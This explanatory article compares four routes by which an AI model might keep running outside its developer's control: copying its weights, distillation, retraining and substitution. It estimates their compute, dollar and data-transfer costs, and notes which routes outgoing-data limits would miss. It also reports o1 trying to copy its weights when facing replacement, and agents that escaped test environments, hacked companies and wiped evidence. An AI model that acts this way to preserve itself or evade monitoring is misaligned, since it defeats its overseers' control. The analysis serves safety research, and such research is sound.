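# Whether an AI model can copy or rebuild itself without its training compute

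## What copying and rebuilding a model each require

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, plus the software that runs it. Producing the file takes a data centre months, while running it takes far fewer chips. Since at least 2023, researchers have asked whether an AI system could use that difference to keep running outside its developer's control. Very few organisations could train the model again, but a rented server may be enough to run a copy of the file. There are also partial approaches, such as training a smaller model to imitate the larger one. These routes differ greatly in what they require and in how much of the original model they preserve.

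### What a trained model consists of

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units, where each weight is the strength of one connection between two units. A program sets the weights during training. The network predicts the next piece of a text, and the program compares the prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the weights hold whatever the model has learned to do. RAND, an American policy research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of all its spending on data, algorithms and computing, which a thief can obtain by taking the file.

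Calculation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication or addition. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, and training takes about six because corrections have to travel back through the whole network. Training takes far more calculation than running the model mainly because it involves so many more tokens. For a model with 27 billion weights, training on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand-token reply takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the training run takes as much calculation as about thirty billion replies.

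That total, used once to produce the weights, is the model's training compute. Inference compute is the compute needed to run the finished model. Here memory is often a tighter limit than calculation, because the chips have to hold all the weights at once. At two bytes per weight, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used one A100 to run a model of this size, Qwen3.6-27B, and two H100s, a newer chip, to run its larger relative with 122 billion weights. By contrast, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

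Developers train models in stages. A long, general stage of training on huge amounts of text comes first and produces a base model, which can continue a piece of writing but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. The later stages, called post-training, are usually much shorter and shape the model's skills and manner.

A model's weights on their own turn text into more text. To act over many steps, a model needs an agent harness (many papers say "scaffold"), the program around it that lets it use tools and keep notes. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes the loop the harness runs. A user gives the harness a task, and the harness combines it with the standing instructions and sends the text to the model. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text,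 and sends all of it back to the model. The loop repeats until the task is done.

In this arrangement, the model has no information from earlier calls except what the harness sends it again. The agent's memory of its current job is therefore text stored outside the weights, and it is usually tiny compared with them. Copying an agent's instructions and memory requires only the ability to copy files.

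### Four routes

An AI could continue elsewhere by any of four routes.

| Route | What must be in hand | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The weights file, a connection to move it over, chips to run it | Everything training put into the model |
| Distillation | A record of the model's outputs, a base model, chips for a shorter training run | Some capability |
| Retraining from scratch | Training data, the training method, a data centre | Nothing directly, though the new model may have similar abilities |
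| Substitution | The harness, instructions and memory, a freely available model, chips to run it | Only the instructions, notes and tools |

A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, however many times someone copies it. The difficulty is in moving the file. Experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Redwood Research adds that an agent may not have an outside server ready to receive the file.

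Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control. Self-replication is a model setting up a separate running copy of itself without human help. People often use the terms interchangeably, but a model can do either without the other. A model that sent its weights to a storage server where nothing ever ran them would have exfiltrated itself without replicating. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, can replicate without exfiltration because its weights were never secret. Air and colleagues at the safety research group Palisade Research counted a run as successful replication only if the prompts, weights and harness all reached the new machine and the copy there answered requests.

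**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes two forms that need different kinds of access. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. If the trainer can see these probabilities, the student can learn to match them. They carry a lot of information. For example, they might show that the teacher gave "cat" 60%, "dog" 30%, and nearly everything else close to zero, whereas the finished text shows only that the word was "cat". Training on text alone works with any model whose answers someone can collect. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used this form to pass the reasoning of its R1 model to smaller students.

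Those students were Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had made. Distillation takes much less compute than a full training run because it starts from an existing model that can already read and write. The result is therefore a different model from the teacher, with different weights and some of the teacher's abilities.

Much of the distillation in recent technical reports is less like the situation of an AI cut off from its weights, because it requires access to a running teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores every token, so the teacher has to run throughout training and its token probabilities have to be visible. In most of the cases that Hugging Face describes, the teacher and student also began as the same base model. A developer merging its own specialist models has all of this, but an outsider working from saved answers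 has only the text.

**Retraining from scratch** starts from random values instead of the old model's weights. Even the same data and method would therefore normally produce different weights, though the new model's abilities might be similar. Closed developers publish neither their full data nor their full method, so an AI rebuilding one of their models would have to obtain both, as well as the chips to train on.

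Few people would train a model from scratch if they could download a good base model for free, and the case for starting from a base model may be getting stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. If so, a free base model leaves less of the expensive early work to repeat. But post-training at a leading company is also a substantial job, and experiments are needed to determine how much of it an AI could reproduce.

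In **substitution**, someone, or the agent itself, moves the agent's instructions, memory and tools to a different, freely available model and leaves the original model behind. The new model reads the same notes and continues the same task, though it may be much less capable. Whether the result is still "the same AI" depends partly on how the term is defined, and the answer may not matter much to someone whose computer the agent is attacking.

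Part of the Palisade experiment comes close to substitution. Air and colleagues also tested Claude and GPT models, which had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights and harness to install on the target machine. In the successful runs, Qwen ended up running there. Full substitution would also give Qwen the first agent's notes and goals.

A harness could also move to a new machine and keep calling its original model over the internet. The agent would then retain all of its ability, but it would still depend on the developer, who could stop accepting its requests.

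### Why a closed model is normally without its weights

When a company offers a model only through its own interface, the weights sit on the company's inference servers. The harness usually runs on a second machine, and the commands the model writes run on a third. Redwood Research expects this separation even where "everyone involved is being pretty careless", because it is the convenient way to build such systems. Its post gives the example of a Claude agent working on someone's laptop. The model runs in Anthropic's data centre, where its weights are stored, but the agent's commands run on the laptop, which has no access to that data centre. To reach the weights, the agent would have to hack in, and "it has no advantages over any other external hacker".

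The model also cannot read its weights through its own computation. Each token it produces depends on them, but ordinary use outputs only the tokens, not the weights. Nearly every closed model therefore works without access to its own weights nearly all of the time.

The exception is an agent that does AI research inside the developer's own company. Redwood Research concedes that some of this research probably requires weights on the same machine where the agent runs its code, but recommends sending the agent's queries to a shared inference server wherever possible, because the company can monitor that server. An agent with direct access to the weights file is in a very different position from the one on the laptop, so any claim about what "the model" could do has to specify which agent is meant.

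Almost none of this applies to open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models "come with no undo button", because anyone can download the weights and pass them on indefinitely. Some of the Palisade agents worked out that the file containing Qwen's weights was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, instead of copying it from the first machine. According to Air and colleagues, nobody had suggested this. When the weights are public, the remaining requirement is to find a computer able to run them.

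### From "autonomous replication" to the incidents of 2026

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) named the concern "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, and defined it as the ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. They worked on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became the independent organisation METR. The AI they had in mind would earn money, buy computing power with it, and install its weights and harness on the new machines. This assumes that the AI has a copy of its weights. The agents they built had no such copy, because they were programs that called a model through its developer's interface.

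According to Air and colleagues, METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024, and a 2025 test suite, RepliBench, scored separate skills such as obtaining resources and exfiltrating model weights. Their own study of May 2026 combined breaking into a machine and copying onto it in a single run. These are mostly capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something when told to, rather than propensity tests, which measure whether it does so unasked. An early and much-quoted propensity result comes from OpenAI's report on its o1 model, excerpted by Willison (2024). In 2% of cases where o1 came across memos about its replacement, it tried to copy what it took to be its weights.

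Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to bring in its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Both companies therefore stopped treating the ability as a formal trigger at about the time that tests began to show the whole sequence working.

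Real incidents followed in the summer of 2026, and much of the language used to describe them was loose. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) used "escape" for models that had got out of internal testing and hacked companies. Fortune (2026) used "going rogue" for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and for a third, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had made fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. A commentator quoted in the same article objected to the phrase because, he said, the agents in the Anthropic case were doing what people had told them to do.

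Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types of event: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, as human criminals do every day. In the plain senses of the other terms, an AI breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment where its developer deployed it, fully escapes when it runs somewhere the developer can't switch it off, and infiltrates as an insider when it abuses access that an organisation gave it. Sourbut holds that AI systems have already broken in and broken out, and that full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

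In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain their commands and then broke into Hugging Face's computers. Neither step gives a model access to its own weights, which are normally stored on a different set of machines. To reach them, a model would also have to break into its developer's systems. In an earlier incident, Mythos escaped its test environment and exploited real vulnerabilities, but Air and colleagues note that no weights were transferred.

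Substitution requires none of the developer's weights. An agent that had escaped could download an open-weight model, pass on its notes and leave that model running as its successor on outside hardware. A developer that checked only whether its own weights had been copied out would not detect this.

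## Calculations of what each route would cost

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (also called weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, running the network takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to correct the weights takes the other four, two to find how each weight affected the error and two to pass the error back to the previous layer. The formula omits a part of the calculation that grows with the length of each text, but this adds only about 5% for the model and texts in the example below.

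Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many blocks. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Training it therefore takes roughly as much compute as training a 37-billion-parameter model, but a computer running it has to hold all 671 billion.

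### Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter student

Of the six students that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, one started from Qwen2.5-32B, a free base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training set, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. One pass through it takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

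DeepSeek made two or three passes, so the full run took between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

An H100, the chip that most rental prices refer to, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training runs reach perhaps 40% of that speed, so one pass takes about 575 GPU-hours and the full run takes 1,150 to 1,700. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts on-demand rental at $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39. At the median price, the full run costs $3,900 to $5,800. Training also takes more memory than running a model, because the program stores its corrections alongside the weights. A common allowance is 16 bytes per weight, or 512 gigabytes here. One server with eight H100s could hold that and would finish the full run in six to nine days.

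The base model cost far more. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens of general training text for the series. If the 32-billion-parameter model trained on all of it, the sum is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is over 4,000 times as much compute as one pass through R1's outputs, and 1,400 to 2,100 times as much as the full distillation run. It would take 2.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $8 million at the same rental price, or 34 years on the eight-chip server.

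*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the compute for R1, the teacher, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's base model therefore took nearly as much compute as the teacher. Distillation took little compute only because Alibaba had already trained the base model and given it away. An AI that had to train its own base model would save almost no compute by distilling, since distillation accounts for less than a thousandth of the total.

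The route therefore depends on what companies choose to release. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving further towards closed models, though the base models it has already published will stay in circulation.

A middle route is to start from the teacher's own public base model and repeat the post-training. DeepSeek reports that R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, and puts the cost at $294,000. That is around a hundred times the GPU time of the distillation run, but a small fraction of the cost of training a base model. This route would also require DeepSeek's training problems and methods, which a record of R1's answers doesn't contain.

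### Paying for the teacher's outputs

The training figure leaves out the cost of generating 4.3 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for that model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $50. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists much lower prices for its V4 models, with a discount outside peak hours.

| Source of the outputs | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 4.3 billion tokens |
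|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $215,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $172,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.98 to $3.96 | $8,500 to $17,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.66 to $1.32 | $2,800 to $5,700 |

Training the 32-billion-parameter student costs about $0.45 per million tokens for each pass, or $1.36 for three passes. If the teacher's price is above $1.36 per million tokens, the outputs cost more than three passes of training on them. V4 Flash's price is close to that level. At Fable's price, the outputs cost at least thirty times as much as the training, and a student would need over 900 billion active parameters for three passes to cost as much as the outputs.

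Anthropic halved the price of its previous generation of models for work submitted in batches, but the same discount on Fable 5.2 would still leave a bill of $86,000. Discarding wrong answers raises the bill. DeepSeek had R1 answer each reasoning problem several times and kept only the correct answers. If one answer in four is correct, a buyer pays for four times as many tokens as the student model is trained on.

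Generating the outputs on one's own hardware is cheaper. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, creating its data, although some of the examples came from an earlier project. That was several times the GPU time needed to train the 32-billion-parameter student on that data.

For an AI cut off from its weights, the cost depends on whether it can read a large existing archive of its own answers. If it can, it doesn't need to buy any outputs. If it has to generate them through the developer's interface, someone has to pay, and the developer sees every request. Time is a smaller obstacle. DeepSeek allows an account 500 simultaneous requests to V4 Pro, and at an assumed 50 tokens a second for each, generating 4.3 billion tokens would take two days.

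These figures are for a set that is mostly mathematics and code. R1's student kept most of its teacher's scores on mathematics tests, but copying a wider range of abilities would probably take more text. At 100 billion tokens, Fable's outputs would cost $4 million, and one pass of training on them would cost about $45,000.

### Memory for running a copy

The memory needed to hold a copied model is its total number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. Developers usually train at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and can then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save space. The table gives the size of the weights in gigabytes and, in brackets, the number of 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold them.

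| Model | Total parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 (1) | 27 (1) | 14 (1) |
| R1's Qwen student | 32 billion | 64 (1) | 32 (1) | 16 (1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 (17) | 671 (9) | 336 (5) |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 2,080 (26) | 1,040 (13) | 520 (7) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 (70) | 2,800 (35) | 1,400 (18) |

The Chinese developer Moonshot makes the Kimi models. The parameter counts come from InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025) and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. The chip counts are minimums because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and this memory grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users.

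A large model also needs fast links between its chips. One user on Hugging Face warns that without them Kimi K3 would take minutes to produce each token. Eighteen H100s spread across different providers would therefore be little use, and the realistic minimum is three neighbouring servers with eight H100s each. Newer chips have more memory, and Hugging Face lists a single Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as suitable for Kimi K3.

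At $3.39 per chip per hour, a 27-billion-parameter model running on one chip costs about $2,500 a month. R1 at 8 bits needs one more chip than a standard server holds, so it requires two servers, which cost $54 an hour, or about $40,000 a month. Kimi K3 needs three servers, which cost $81 an hour, or about $59,000 a month. These costs are substantial for an agent that has to find the money itself, though trivial for a company. Chips may also be hard to find, since on-demand capacity was sold out across all types of GPU in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

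A copy rounded to 4 bits is not identical to the original and usually loses some accuracy. Moonshot avoided much of this loss by training Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights through its later stages. If an AI instead rounded a 16-bit file after training, the copy might lose more accuracy.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their models' parameter counts, so the memory a leading closed model needs is uncertain. If their models are about the size of Kimi K3, a stolen copy would need a few servers.

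### What has to cross the network

A token is roughly four characters, according to Puter's *DeepSeek API Pricing* (2026), and an English character takes one byte, so four billion tokens of text take up about 16 gigabytes. R1's weights are 20 to 80 times larger, depending on their precision. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending the text would take about two minutes, and sending the weights at 8 bits would take about an hour and a half. Ordinary compression would shrink the text but barely reduce the size of the weights.

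A limit on outgoing data that would catch someone copying the weights could easily miss a full training set for a student model. The model's outputs also leave the developer's network all day as answers to customers.

The advantage disappears if the record includes the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens. Storing a two-byte probability for each at every one of 4.3 billion steps would take 1.3 million gigabytes, about two thousand times the size of R1's weights. Anyone saving probabilities would have to keep only those of the few most likely tokens at each step.

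The data for retraining from scratch is also large, at about 72,000 gigabytes for 18 trillion tokens. Substitution needs the least data. The agent can download the replacement model from a public site, and instructions and notes long enough to fill a million-token context window, the most text Kimi K3 can take in at once, come to 4 megabytes.

### Retraining from scratch, now and later

Training a model of R1's class no longer requires one of the world's largest data centres. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers planned its general training around 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for about 70 days. That is about 860,000 chip-hours, which would cost $4.3 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule puts its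 training compute at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also close to R1's.

Matching a current leading model takes much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. At the H100 speed and price used for the student, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 69 million GPU-hours and cost $235 million. Neither this sum nor the South Korean one includes failed runs or the experiments needed to find a working method. Epoch AI notes that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments.

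The compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year as methods and data improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives the most recent overall estimate: a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50 times. The table applies those rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and holds the rental price constant.

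| | Falling 2× a year | Falling 10× a year | Falling 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP ($118 million) | 10²⁵ ($24 million) | 2 × 10²⁴ ($4.7 million) |
| After 3 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ ($29 million) | 10²³ ($235,000) | 8 × 10²⁰ ($1,900) |
| After 5 years | 3 × 10²⁴ ($7.4 million) | 10²¹ ($2,400) | 3 × 10¹⁷ (under $1) |

After about 17 months at the middle rate, matching today's leading models would take no more compute than R1 did. After four and a half years, it would take no more than distilling the 32-billion-parameter student did. The bottom right cell is absurd, because a rate that may be possible for a year can't simply be compounded for five. The middle column is somewhat doubtful for the same reason.

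The evidence is weak for any particular estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which it halves every six to eight months, a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60. The 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which finds the models that reached each level of ability with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. Few models have published compute figures, so such lines often rest on a handful of points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for falls of this kind and found factors from 2 to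 400 a year, with a median near 10, but called the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's author gives a best guess of 10 but writes that it might change from day to day.

If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year instead of 10-fold, matching today's leading models would still take 4 × 10²³ FLOP after five years, about 400 times the figure in the middle column.

There are two reasons to think an actor with few chips would do worse than the middle column. The first is that some improvements work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: a switch to the transformer design behind today's language models and a better balance between model size and training data. In one example from the paper, cited by Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6 times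 as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Someone retraining with less and less compute may therefore lose part of the gain. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³.

The other objection is that some of the measured progress comes from distillation. The usual accounting omits the compute used to train the teacher, so the student looks very efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. An AI starting from scratch, with no teacher, could not count on a similar reduction in compute.

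Some efficiency gains don't depend on a teacher model. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's design with a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2. Cheaper hardware should help a little too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites growth of about 1.3 times a year in the amount of computation a dollar buys, which would cut costs nearly fourfold over five years. But SemiAnalysis found that the rental price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

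### Measured and assumed inputs

The most reliable inputs are the published ones: parameter counts, the size of DeepSeek's training set and the price lists. The file sizes follow almost directly from these. The FLOP figures also depend on the 6ND approximation and, for the student's base model, on the assumption that it was trained on all 18 trillion tokens.

The dollar figures for training are less certain because they depend on how much of a chip's rated speed a run achieves. Epoch AI assumed 30% in a similar estimate for older chips, and using 30% instead of 40% raises the GPU-hours by a third. Rental prices also vary sixfold between providers. Both uncertainties are far too small to close the gap of more than a thousandfold between distilling a student and training its base model. The estimated future cost of retraining, however, depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of progress.

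| Route | Training compute | Approximate cost | Data to move | Least certain input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | None | $3 an hour (27 billion parameters) to $81 an hour (2.8 trillion at 4 bits) | 54 to 1,400 GB | Size of closed models |
| Distillation into a free 32-billion-parameter model | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | $4,000 to $6,000 for training, plus $3,000 to $215,000 for outputs | 16 GB of text | How much text is enough |
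| Retraining a leading model from scratch | Over 10²⁶ FLOP now; perhaps 10²³ in three years | $235 million now; perhaps $235,000 in three years | 72,000 GB or more | Yearly fall in compute needed |
| Substitution | None | $3 to $81 an hour to run the new model | A few megabytes, plus a public download | How well the new model does the old one's work |

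## Experiments in training a new model on another's outputs

Training a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers costs a few thousand dollars, but that price doesn't measure how much of R1's ability the student gains. A good score on a mathematics test could come from what the student learned from its teacher or from what its free base model could already do. Since 2023, researchers have measured how close students get to their teachers, and some have tried to separate these two sources of ability.

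### How a student learns from a teacher

Distilling from text means collecting the teacher's answers, filtering them, and training the student to predict them. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the first two steps in full in *s1*. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model write out its reasoning (a "reasoning trace") and an answer for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. They then discarded any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496. They drew most of their final 1,000 examples from this pool, favoring long traces and a wide spread of subjects.

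Projects differ in how they filter the teacher model's outputs. DeepSeek discarded R1's wrong answers, while Muennighoff and colleagues kept Gemini's because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a further step, in which developers use another closed model to correct the traces' grammar and put the reasoning into a consistent form.

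The last step works like general training, with the teacher's answer to each question as the text to predict. If q(x) is the probability that the student gave to x, the token the teacher actually wrote, then the loss (the error that training reduces) is

loss from text = −log q(x).

A trainer who can see the teacher's probabilities can use all of them. With p(a) for the teacher's probability of token a and q(a) for the student's, the loss becomes

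loss from probabilities = −Σ p(a) × log q(a),

summed over every token in the vocabulary. Some trainers first flatten both sets of probabilities with a setting called temperature, which gives unlikely tokens more weight.

In the earlier example, the teacher gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and everything else 10%. If the student gives them 60%, 5% and 35%, training on the teacher's probabilities raises "dog", leaves "cat" unchanged and lowers everything else. Training on a text where the teacher wrote "cat" raises "cat" and lowers every other word, including "dog", which was already too low. Over many samples of the same sentence, "dog" would turn up 30% of the time and the corrections would average out to the same result. Training on text therefore moves the student towards the same target, but with much more noise, and an archive usually has only one sample of each sentence.

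An outsider normally gets only the text a model outputs, and often not all of it. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) notes that providers such as OpenAI encrypt their models' reasoning to prevent distillation and return at most a summary. The developer's records might contain the full reasoning, so an AI with access to them could have better training material than one limited to what customers receive.

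*On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) points out another weakness of training on the teacher's text. The student learns to continue that text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains that on-policy distillation avoids this problem because the teacher scores the student's own attempts.

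The main alternative to on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to success. A thousand-token attempt may earn only one reward in reinforcement learning, whereas a teacher model can give feedback on every token. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba reported that, for its Qwen3 models, on-policy distillation used about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. But *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that the teacher's feedback helps most on failed attempts, and that no single recipe works in every case.

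On-policy distillation may not need a teacher that stays available throughout training. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), students that made all their attempts before training began were often at least as accurate as students that kept making new ones. An AI that expected to lose access to its weights could in principle grade a student's attempts in one batch beforehand, but it would still need a way to record its own token probabilities.

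### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early results with text alone were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

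On standard tests, however, the students did no better than their base models at factual questions, coding or a broad exam of academic subjects, and extra training data sometimes made them worse. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When asked how one algorithm improved on another, one student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

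Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about Wikipedia-style facts, a student model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations to the training data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a better base model or an imitation dataset closer in size to the data used for general training.

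Since then, the free base models have become much stronger and the training text has changed. The 2023 conversations mostly gave ChatGPT's conclusions with little of the working behind them.

### Students trained on reasoning traces

DeepSeek trained R1's student models on R1's outputs, including its reasoning. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own, so their gains over the base models came entirely from learning to predict R1's text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, and includes OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o for comparison.

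| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary school students, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions on which experts with doctorates in the field scored 69.7%.

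The 32-billion-parameter student achieves 91% of R1's score on AIME, 97% on MATH-500 and 87% on GPQA. Smaller students lose much more on some benchmarks than on others. The smallest still achieves 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but on GPQA it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It is far better than GPT-4o at mathematics but far worse at science. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad set of capabilities.

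AIME has only 30 questions, so a single run is a poor measure. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of the 14-billion-parameter student scored from 56.7% to 80% on the 2024 exam. The average was about 70%, which agrees with DeepSeek's figure. The student averaged about 51% on the 2025 exam. R1 itself dropped much less, to 75%, though DeepSeek measured this on 15 questions. The student may have learned methods that work less reliably on unfamiliar problems, or the older problems may have been in the training data.

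Training on far fewer traces can also produce large gains. Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, on their 1,000 Gemini traces. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%, compared with 60% for Gemini, and its GPQA score rose from 49% to 56.6%. By the paper's grading, only 53.6% of the traces reached the correct answer.

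The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a thousand traces picked at random gave 36.7% on AIME, and using all 59,000 gave 53.3%. The full set yielded one more correct answer than the selected thousand but took 56 times as many GPU-hours.

The headline score for s1 was higher, at 56.7%, because the software added the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop reasoning during use, which made it continue. This added two correct answers out of 30, and the rise from 26.7% to 50% doesn't depend on it. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found that the apparent link between longer reasoning and better scores came mainly from scores falling when reasoning was cut short. Models showed the same pattern with or without distillation.

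### When distillation beats ordinary training

In all these experiments, the student began as a finished model. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation from the very start of training, with full access to the teacher's probabilities. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on ordinary web text. A lower loss means better prediction. They fitted the student's loss, L_S, with the formula

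L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the results. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data, so a big enough student with enough data ends up with the teacher's loss. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

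g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁).

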